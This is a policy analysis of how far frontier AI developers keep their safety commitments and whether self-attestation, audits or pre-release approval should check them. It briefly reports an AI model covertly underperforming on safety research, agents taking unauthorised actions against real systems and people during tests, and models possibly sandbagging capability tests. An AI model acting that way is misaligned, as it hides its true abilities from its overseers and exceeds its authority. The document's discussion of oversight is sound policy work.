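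### How far companies kept the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it had done what it promised.

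The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30. Apple scored lowest, with four, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied a great deal from one promise to another:

| Promise | Companies that showed they kept it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report the model's capabilities | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
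| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Companies were less likely to keep promises that cost money and impress few customers. The theory of voluntary disclosure predicts roughly this pattern, although 16 companies are too few to test it well.

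Of the eight commitments, companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 percent. Half of them received full credit automatically because they don't make models that produce such material. The other eight still averaged 84 percent.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages, 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results. The lower one must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds, so the average can't be higher than about 21 percent.

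A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Except under the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and a company has good reason to keep its defences secret from thieves. Scores could also be too high, because the researchers took each company's documents at face value. The wording of the promises made scoring less certain too. Two researchers scored every answer separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480.

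The scores also can't show that signing changed any company's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to what the commitments required. A company that would have red-teamed its models anyway has kept its commitment, but the commitment didn't change what it did.

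### What the safety frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, giving lower marks for wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will". The median framework scored 18 percent. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent.

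These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that, for each criterion, copied the best provision in any of the twelve frameworks would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more by using provisions that other companies have already written.

The frameworks were especially weak on letting outsiders check the company's work:

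| What the framework could promise | Best score | Companies with that score |
|---|---|---|
| Regular outside audits | 90% | G42 |
| Outside repetition of tests for dangerous capabilities | 50% | Anthropic |
| An outside check that security is good enough | 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| An outside check that safeguards against misuse are good enough | 25% | OpenAI, G42 |
| No interference with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All twelve |

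G42, an Emirati company, scores well in this table and came third overall. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which the paper discloses in a footnote. The researchers published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scores were generous, but an independent grader would have been better.

Anthropic's framework promised a third-party compliance review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the company had written a report on a model's dangers, but wouldn't have to check whether the report was right. The private auditors who gave the Peanut Corporation of America a "superior" rating worked in much the same way.

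The grades measure what companies wrote down, so a developer with excellent security would score badly if its document were thin, and a developer would score well for a good document even if it ignored it. Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for having a danger threshold without judging whether the level was sensible.

Under SB 53, a company can now be penalised for departing from its own framework, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to weaken the text. A commitment that "we may consider pausing" is much harder to break than one that "we will stop training if the model passes this test".

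Some companies had weakened their written commitments before the law took effect. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to outside red-teaming of its safeguards. By August, xAI said only that it "may" give outside red teams fuller versions of its publications. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had included a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research. The company replaced it with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which gives no figure. Neither company gave a clear reason for its change.

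In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. It published a long explanation, so outsiders could at least dispute its reasons, but they had no way to stop the change.

### Late reports and disputed breaches

Developers usually publish a safety report, called a model card or system card, when they release an important model. Anyone can check whether they did so on time, with no access to the company. Several have been late or missing:

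- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company said that the first release had been experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It said that the model wasn't a frontier model and didn't need one.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. It published a card in August.

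Grok 4 also shows how a company can change the limits it is supposed to observe. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the month after the model's release, left the thresholds out.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

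That dispute resembles the one over Tesla's Cybercab, where the truth of the certification depends on what "applicable" means. Google and OpenAI likewise defended their missing reports by citing the type of release or model involved. A developer that both writes and interprets the rule has an advantage in any such dispute, even if it acts in good faith.

These cases don't show how often companies break their promises, because critics found them by watching the best-known releases. A regulator could easily measure the rate by listing every frontier model released in a year and comparing each release date with the date of the model's safety report.

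### Self-assessment around the world

The American laws are typical in leaving the assessment to the developer. Schwab and colleagues examined 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Ninety, or 66 percent, rely on self-assessment. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some allow both.

Only six of the 136 are binding law. Two of these, one in the EU and one in South Korea, place requirements on the company that built the model. (The paper's summary lists only the EU.) Most provisions that call for a safety test don't define a passing result, so a company could truthfully report that it had done the test however badly the model performed.

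Counting provisions is a crude measure, because one strict law can matter more than 20 pages of guidance. More of the provisions apply to organisations that use AI than to those that provide it, and the sample leaves out the United States and China. The count describes how governments have written their rules but does not measure how carefully companies assess themselves.

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried self-certification on a system that reads emotions from the faces of people watching an interactive film, to see what problems the process would catch. EU law classes emotion recognition as high-risk. They had already assessed the original software using its documentation and a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. This time they rebuilt the model so that they could test and improve it.

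The model's documented accuracy at choosing the right one of four emotions was about 54 percent. In testing, its average confidence in an answer was only about 27 percent, barely above the 25 percent of a blind guess. Its confidence scores were therefore almost useless for telling good answers from bad ones, which nobody could have learned from the accuracy figure.

The researchers then built a better model, which was 68 percent accurate, and certified it as reliable and fair. Their results raise doubts about its fairness, because the model was right only 46 percent of the time for people aged 70 and over, below the 60 percent minimum they had set for the system as a whole. They accepted this because they couldn't find more training pictures and older people weren't the installation's main audience. They also assessed only two of the catalogue's six areas, for lack of time.

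Autischer and colleagues disclosed all of this, and they had no product to sell. A company could make the same choices and announce that its system had passed, without disclosing them. The trial covers one small model and can't show how often self-certification goes wrong, but it shows how much a certifier decides before reaching the result, including which areas to examine and which failures to excuse.

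### Outside checks at the leading developers

Governments have begun to test frontier models before release, mostly at the developers' invitation. Britain's AI Security Institute looks for dangerous capabilities and tries to break through safeguards, but it has no statutory powers and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, of which only the EU's can act on what it finds.

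US President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing frontier models on 2 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). A framework that followed in August lets companies submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). Thirty days is long enough to find some serious faults, but testing is voluntary, and the developer that officials would most want to examine is likely to skip it.

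Private evaluators have recently gained better access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, employee-like access. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

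OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These arrangements improve on the 2025 frameworks, none of which included a promise not to interfere with outside findings. An evaluator inside the company may also see records that nobody prepared for an inspector, whereas the certifier visited PIP's implant factory by appointment. Boeing's representatives also had inside access, but METR's staff don't work for the company they examine, and they can publish their findings.

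Redaction is harder to judge because readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained an embarrassing finding or something the company had good reason to remove, such as the details of a security hole or a recipe for a weapon. Delay could matter more, because if a company releases a model in March and a critical report appears in May, its customers have used the model for two months without the warning.

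Unlike banks, which can't choose their examiners, the developers also chose these evaluators. The accord's auditors will be in a still weaker position if the companies both select and pay them, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. So far the accord's published dates don't settle what the auditors must examine, so a company could meet the 31 December deadline whether its auditor's report was excellent or worthless.

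### China's approval before launch

China has the main working example of prior approval. Since August 2023, a company has had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules call this a filing, but in practice companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept it before they launch, so it works as an approval.

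Much of the evidence still comes from the applicant. Under a technical standard issued in February 2024, companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and can run the assessment themselves or hire someone else to run it. Officials also put questions to the model. The standard mostly covers banned political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so an approved chatbot may not have passed a test of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

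The requirement hasn't kept many companies off the market. The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. But the requirement did delay some launches. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public at the end of August, after getting approval. The requirement can't account for the whole delay, because Baidu was still improving the product during those five months.

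No one knows whether registration has made Chinese services safer. Officials publish a list of the services they accept but not of those they refuse, so the published record doesn't show how many bad products they stopped. Comparing China with other countries would be difficult too, because Chinese companies also face strict censorship after launch. The rule covers only services for the public in China, so a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it.

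### Whether the commitments reduced risk

There is reasonably good evidence that companies have kept some of their promises. Twelve companies have published frameworks, most of the large developers report test results, and two have given outside evaluators access. There is far less evidence that these steps made a disaster less likely. Stelling and colleagues say that better frameworks could substantially improve safety, but they present the link between a framework's quality and lower risk as an assumption.

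Some companies have held back a model they considered dangerous. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, and by June 2026 it had added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune. Keeping a powerful hacking tool from the general public probably reduced misuse. But Anthropic might have done the same without signing any commitments, since a major attack using its product would have badly damaged the company.

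Testing has also uncovered real hazards. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. These reports are useful because developers can fix a fault only if they know about it. But we can't tell whether the reports reduced risk without knowing what the companies changed afterwards and whether the behaviour stopped.

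Countries are poorly prepared to collect information about AI incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Aviation regulators learn much from near misses, which are far more common than crashes.

Public incident counts can't show whether the frameworks work. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 percent, while more companies were publishing frameworks. But many more people were also using AI, journalists were paying it more attention, and most of the recorded incidents have little to do with the catastrophes that the frameworks are meant to prevent. As with Tesla's robotaxis, the count would need to be divided by some measure of use, and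 developers don't publish a suitable one.

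## Which frontier AI commitments could rest on attestation

The safety commitments of frontier AI developers vary in how easily they can be checked. Anyone can confirm online that a developer published a document by a certain date, but there is no reliable way to confirm that a model doesn't deceive people. Experience in other sectors suggests treating these commitments differently. American regulators, for example, accept a company's word about a desktop computer's radio noise but not about a heart implant.

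### Five conditions for accepting a signature

A regulator can reasonably accept a company's signed statement if five conditions hold:

1. The requirement is exact. A lamp's radio emissions are either within the limit or over it, whereas Tesla and NHTSA disagree about which brake rules are "applicable" to a car with no pedal.
2. The signer can know whether the company meets it. Boeing's chief project engineer approved a change to MCAS without knowing that the software relied on a single sensor.
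3. Someone can check cheaply later. Danish taxpayers rarely hid income that their employers had also reported.
4. Harm before discovery is limited or reversible. A noisy lamp spoils reception until someone switches it off, but Massengill's medicine killed more than 100 people.
5. The expected penalty exceeds the gain. Canada's $5,000 maximum fine for a misleading supplement label failed this condition.

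If either of the first two conditions fails, the signature carries little information, and a bigger fine won't fix that. If the third and fifth hold only when someone inspects the company's own records, the regulator needs random audits. If the fourth fails, finding out later is too late, so the check has to come first.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out, however, that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting with broad principles for most AI safety practices, with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and adding specific rules over time. Under this approach, many requirements would fail the first condition for years, so attestation would be weakest early on, when regulators know least.

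### Eight commitments

| Commitment | Exact? | Can the signer know? | Cheap to check later? | Harm limited or reversible? | Penalty above the gain? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, if the rule lists the contents | Yes | Yes, anyone can look | Yes, a late document does little direct harm | Probably, as leaving it out gains little | Attestation |
| Report training compute | Yes, once a rule says what counts | Yes, from its own logs | Fairly, using chip records and invoices | Usually, unless a low figure exempts a dangerous model | Only with audits | Attestation with random audit |
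| Run named tests before release | Yes, if the rule names the version and effort | Yes | Yes, if the company keeps logs and the tested model | Partly, since a skipped test may hide a danger | Only with audits and larger fines | Attestation with random audit |
| Report incidents on time | Partly, as "serious" needs a definition | Only for incidents it notices | Partly, through victims, customers and staff | Usually, though a late warning lets harm spread | Only with audits and larger fines | Attestation with random audit |
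| Protect whistleblowers | Partly: contracts are exact, pressure from a manager isn't | Mostly | Yes, by reading contracts and interviewing leavers | Mostly, through back pay or reinstatement | Only with audits or lawsuits | Attestation with random audit |
| Secure model weights | No, it depends on the attacker | Partly, as a theft may go unnoticed | No, it takes skilled people trying to break in | No, nobody can recall a stolen copy | No | Check before release, and earlier if possible |
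| State that a model lacks a dangerous capability | Partly: a threshold can be exact, an absence can't | No, tests can miss it | No | No | No | Check before release |
| State that a model does not deceive | No, experts lack an agreed test | No | No | No, if people have relied on it for something important | No | Check before release, of the evidence only |

Training compute suits an audit because an auditor can estimate it in two ways. The first is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of pieces of text it trained on, and then by six, the approximate number of operations needed for each parameter and piece of text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion pieces of text would take 1.05 × 10^26 operations, just over California's threshold of 10^26. The second is to multiply the number of chips by their average speed and running time.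 If 50,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and average 40 percent of that speed, they reach 10^26 in about 58 days. If a company reports a total below the threshold but its chips ran for 90 days, it has to explain how it used them for the additional month.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stricter form of this check. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, an inspector re-runs some of the entries, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The method is meant to work against a hostile government with large resources. A site visit and the electricity bill might be enough for a company that has invoices and a landlord.

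Random audits of test results are much better at detecting repeated faking than a single important lie. Suppose a developer files 400 results a year and an auditor re-runs 40 at random. If the developer faked 20 of them, the auditor has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. If it faked only the one result that would have delayed a release, the chance is 10 percent. An auditor should therefore always re-run the few tests that decide whether a model can go on sale, and choose only the rest at random.

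The commitment to protect whistleblowers deserves more auditing than its row in the table suggests, because false statements about any of the other seven commitments are more likely to be caught when employees feel safe speaking up.

### When an honest signature is false

Executives who sign a safety statement rely on tests and research, some of which AI models now help to carry out. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. An executive who relied on such research could sincerely sign a false statement.

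The threat of a fine does little about this, because the company might look hard for the problem and still miss it. Under California's good-faith exemption, the company also faces no penalty for a false statement that was honest and reasonable.

Statements about dangerous capabilities have the same weakness. If a developer asks a model 300 times to carry out some attack and it fails every time, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, a million attempts by the public would produce about 10,000 successes. The 1 percent limit holds only if the testers are as skilled as the attackers and the model performs as well as it can. If the model underperforms during tests, repeating them won't help, just as repeating the emissions tests wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen's diesel cars.

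A signer could truthfully attest to something narrower, such as "we ran this test 300 times on this version, and it succeeded zero times". That statement meets the first two conditions. Someone other than the seller should judge whether the result makes the model safe enough to sell.

### The fine in California against a week's revenue

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's account of a securities filing, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. But revenue isn't the same as the gain from a false statement. Suppose a company of that size falsely states that it has run every required test, and so releases a model a week early:

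| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in a week | $1.29 billion | Reported quarterly revenue, spread evenly over 92 days |
| Extra revenue from the new model | $65 million | Assumption: the model adds 5 percent |
| Gain after costs | $32 million | Assumption: the company keeps half |
| Fine | $1 million | Legal maximum, assuming one violation |
| Chance that the state catches and fines the company | 20 percent | Assumption |
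| Expected penalty | $200,000 | 20 percent of $1 million |

The gain is about 160 times the expected penalty. Even if the state always caught the company, the fine would deter only a false statement that saved less than about five hours. If higher costs left the company with 5 percent of the extra revenue instead of half, it would still gain $3.2 million, three times the maximum fine. How courts count violations matters more than the assumption about costs, because the fines might add up to a large sum if the state could treat each untrue line in a report as a separate violation.

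The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If its revenue for all of 2025 was four times that, the EU could fine it at most $168 million in 2026. A 20 percent chance of that fine is an expected loss of $34 million, which roughly cancels the gain. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its latest level for a year, the maximum would rise to roughly $2 billion. A fine based on last year's revenue is therefore weakest for the fastest-growing companies.

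### Lawsuits, customers and insiders

Damages could deter more than fines do. Suppose the early release adds a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster, and the victims would recover their losses half the time. The expected damages are $50 million, more than the $32 million gain. Half is a generous assumption, because victims of a cyberattack would have to show which model the attackers used and that the missing test would have changed something. The company also couldn't pay the damages from a $500 billion disaster.

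*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), commenting on one blueprint for pre-release checks, treats liability as what would give a developer's other duties consequences, provided the law contains no blanket "safe harbor" protecting companies from lawsuits. It also notes that the blueprint does not define the standard for liability. A law that offered such protection in return for a signed attestation would be worse than no attestation at all, because a company that signed would have less to lose by causing harm.

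The loss from a damaged reputation is harder to estimate. On the same assumptions, a company would have to expect to lose about 2 percent of a quarter's revenue before the loss outweighed the gain. Customers can judge how well a model writes code, but not whether its safety report is accurate, and the people harmed by a misused model may never have been customers.

Insiders raise the chance that a false statement is discovered. If ten people know that a statement is false and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. If the company confines the knowledge to two people, the chance drops to 19 percent. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but likewise say that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and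 how loyal they remain.

A reward of 15 to 30 percent, as under the False Claims Act, would be at most $300,000 on a $1 million fine. That may not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk a career. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the fine would have to be about $160 million to deter the early release, and the same percentages would then give a reward of $24 million to $48 million. If rewards of that size raised the chance of discovery to 60 percent, a fine of $54 million would be enough.

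### The bills before Congress

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models before a rough consensus formed around published safety frameworks. Congress is now considering licensing again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three pending proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

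| Proposal | Who examines the model | What stands between the model and its release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator's approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Standards that the government sets, and a power to block |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | A power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |

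Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It comes closest to the scheme in *Certified Safe*, which sets out the process in more detail:

1. Before training a model above a compute threshold, the developer applies for permission. It describes the model, estimates how its capabilities will progress and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
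2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the regulator checks the results of those experiments against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator sets the conditions under which the developer may release it and the precautions it must keep up afterwards.

Supporters of pre-approval argue that few companies can afford to train frontier models and that they all do it in much the same way, so a regulator would have a short and fairly predictable queue. They also point to aviation. *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths on American commercial flights between 2010 and its publication in 2024, but this leaves out the certification system's best-known failure, the two 737 MAX crashes, because both happened abroad.

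The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval rule binds developers only in proportion to the capacity of the agency running it. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private assessment industry built from nothing. If five companies each released six models a year, and ten people spent four weeks on each model, the agency would need about 26 full-time evaluators. That number seems manageable, but it may be harder to find enough people with the right skills who don't already work for a developer.

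The SAFE AI Act draft would place government staff inside the companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Evaluators who follow a model through training need less time at the end than a reviewer who first learns of it from an application. Unlike Boeing's representatives, these evaluators would work for the government, though years in the same building can make any examiner sympathetic to the company. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the aim is that safety "never depends on a company's promise". The outline still requires companies to write frameworks and report incidents, both of which start from the company's own account.

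There is a serious argument for lighter rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, which combined audits and incident reports with duties that depended on a developer's size. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, supports the act because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He wants competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. That would avoid writing a bad test into law, but competition led garment-factory auditors to cut their visits short. A verifier would be more careful if it had to pay for harm done by models it approved, provided it could afford the damages.

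Anthropic has proposed narrower grounds for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company's draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary refusals. The draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but developers could still choose those evaluators, which leaves out the lesson from Gujarat. Anthropic calls its proposals "sensible policies", but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

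Supporters of federal rules also disagree about whether those rules should override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. The advocacy group ARI joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking senators to keep state laws, have the government set the standards and require independent audits (ARI, 2026).

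### Signed records and later audits

A fourth approach keeps the company's statement but makes it harder to alter or fake. It relies on a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone changes the file. A scheme for safety tests could work like this:

1. The developer computes the fingerprint of the model it tested.
2. It signs a record containing the fingerprint, the version of each test, the number of attempts and every result, and sends the record to the regulator that day.
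3. An auditor later computes the fingerprint of the model on sale. If the two differ, the company is selling something it didn't test.
4. The auditor re-runs some of the tests on the same model.

The third step addresses a problem that approval didn't solve for Canadian supplements or French breast implants, where the product on sale differed from the one on file. It would also flag every harmless update, so the developer would need a new record each time. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard format that lets computers read and compare such records. They warn that certification carries over poorly to AI because a model can behave differently on prompts that weren't tested for certification.

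Secure hardware could let an outsider test a model without seeing its weights. Scher and Thiergart describe chips with a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved, though existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade most checks built into or attached to chips until researchers make substantial progress, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation. Baker and colleagues also note that an inspector can prove that a model scored below some limit on a test without showing that the limit keeps anyone safe, a distinction that a signed record tends to obscure.

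California has chosen something like this approach without the cryptography. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that SB 53 is partly meant to produce evidence for later rules, and that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Since working on the report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves suggest that a state has few people to draw on as independent auditors, though they don't discredit the analysis.

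### Approving a model without an agreed test

The main objection to approval is that a regulator would have no reliable standard to verify models against. *Certified Safe* itself lists what is missing, including a complete set of requirements and experiments that reliably show a model meets them. A regulator that set a pass mark without these could refuse safe models, approve dangerous ones and give the public unjustified confidence in the models it approved.

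This objection weakens attestation at least as much. If no test can show that a model is free of some dangerous capability, a developer that attests to this can't know that the statement is true. An outside reviewer can still ask which tests the company ran, try to steal the weights and look for gaps in the company's argument. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If they are right, this kind of review would be possible before anyone agrees on a pass mark.

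Whether a weak check is worth having depends on how much harm a disaster would do. Suppose that 1 percent of models would cause a disaster and that a check catches half of them. Suppose it also wrongly refuses 10 percent of good models, each worth $1 billion, and delays every release by four weeks, at $32 million a week. The delays and wrong refusals then cost about $228 million per model, and the check pays for itself only if a disaster would do more than $46 billion of harm. If the check caught 80 percent of dangerous models, that threshold would fall to about $29 billion. If it still caught half but only one model in a thousand were dangerous, the threshold would rise to about $460 billion.

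None of those inputs comes from data, but they explain why people who agree that today's tests are poor can disagree about approval. Someone who fears millions of deaths will accept a bad test, while someone who expects a few expensive cyberattacks won't. The inputs also suggest limiting approval to the few claims that involve very large harms, since delaying a release over a late framework wouldn't prevent any of those harms.

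### Harm that nobody can undo

The main objection to attestation is that some failures are discovered too late to undo the harm. If a thief copies a model's weights, fining the developer does not recover them.

Developers can make some harm more reversible by hosting a model on their own computers instead of publishing its weights. They can offer a hosted model to a small group first and switch it off within hours, but they can do neither once anyone can download the weights. A regulator could therefore accept a developer's signed attestation for a hosted model and still require a check before the developer publishes the weights of the same model. Hosting doesn't make all harm reversible, because a hosted model could give someone instructions for a weapon before anyone notices.

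Checking a model at release may also be too late. Before then, a thief can steal the weights, or the developer can lose control of a model it is using internally. ARI and its co-signers asked for examination before internal deployment for this reason, and *Certified Safe* would begin oversight before training. The drawback is that officials would oversee research that may never become a product.

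Delay can do permanent harm too, if a model that would have sped up the search for a treatment waits months for approval. A regulator could reduce that harm by letting hospitals or laboratories use the model under supervision during the review, much as patients in a trial receive a drug that the FDA hasn't yet approved.

Timing is also a weakness of the SAFE AI Act draft. As Hashim and colleagues explain, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, officials could order a developer to switch off a dangerous hosted model, but they would probably still depend on the developer to tell them it was dangerous. If the weights were already public, the order would not remove copies on other people's computers.
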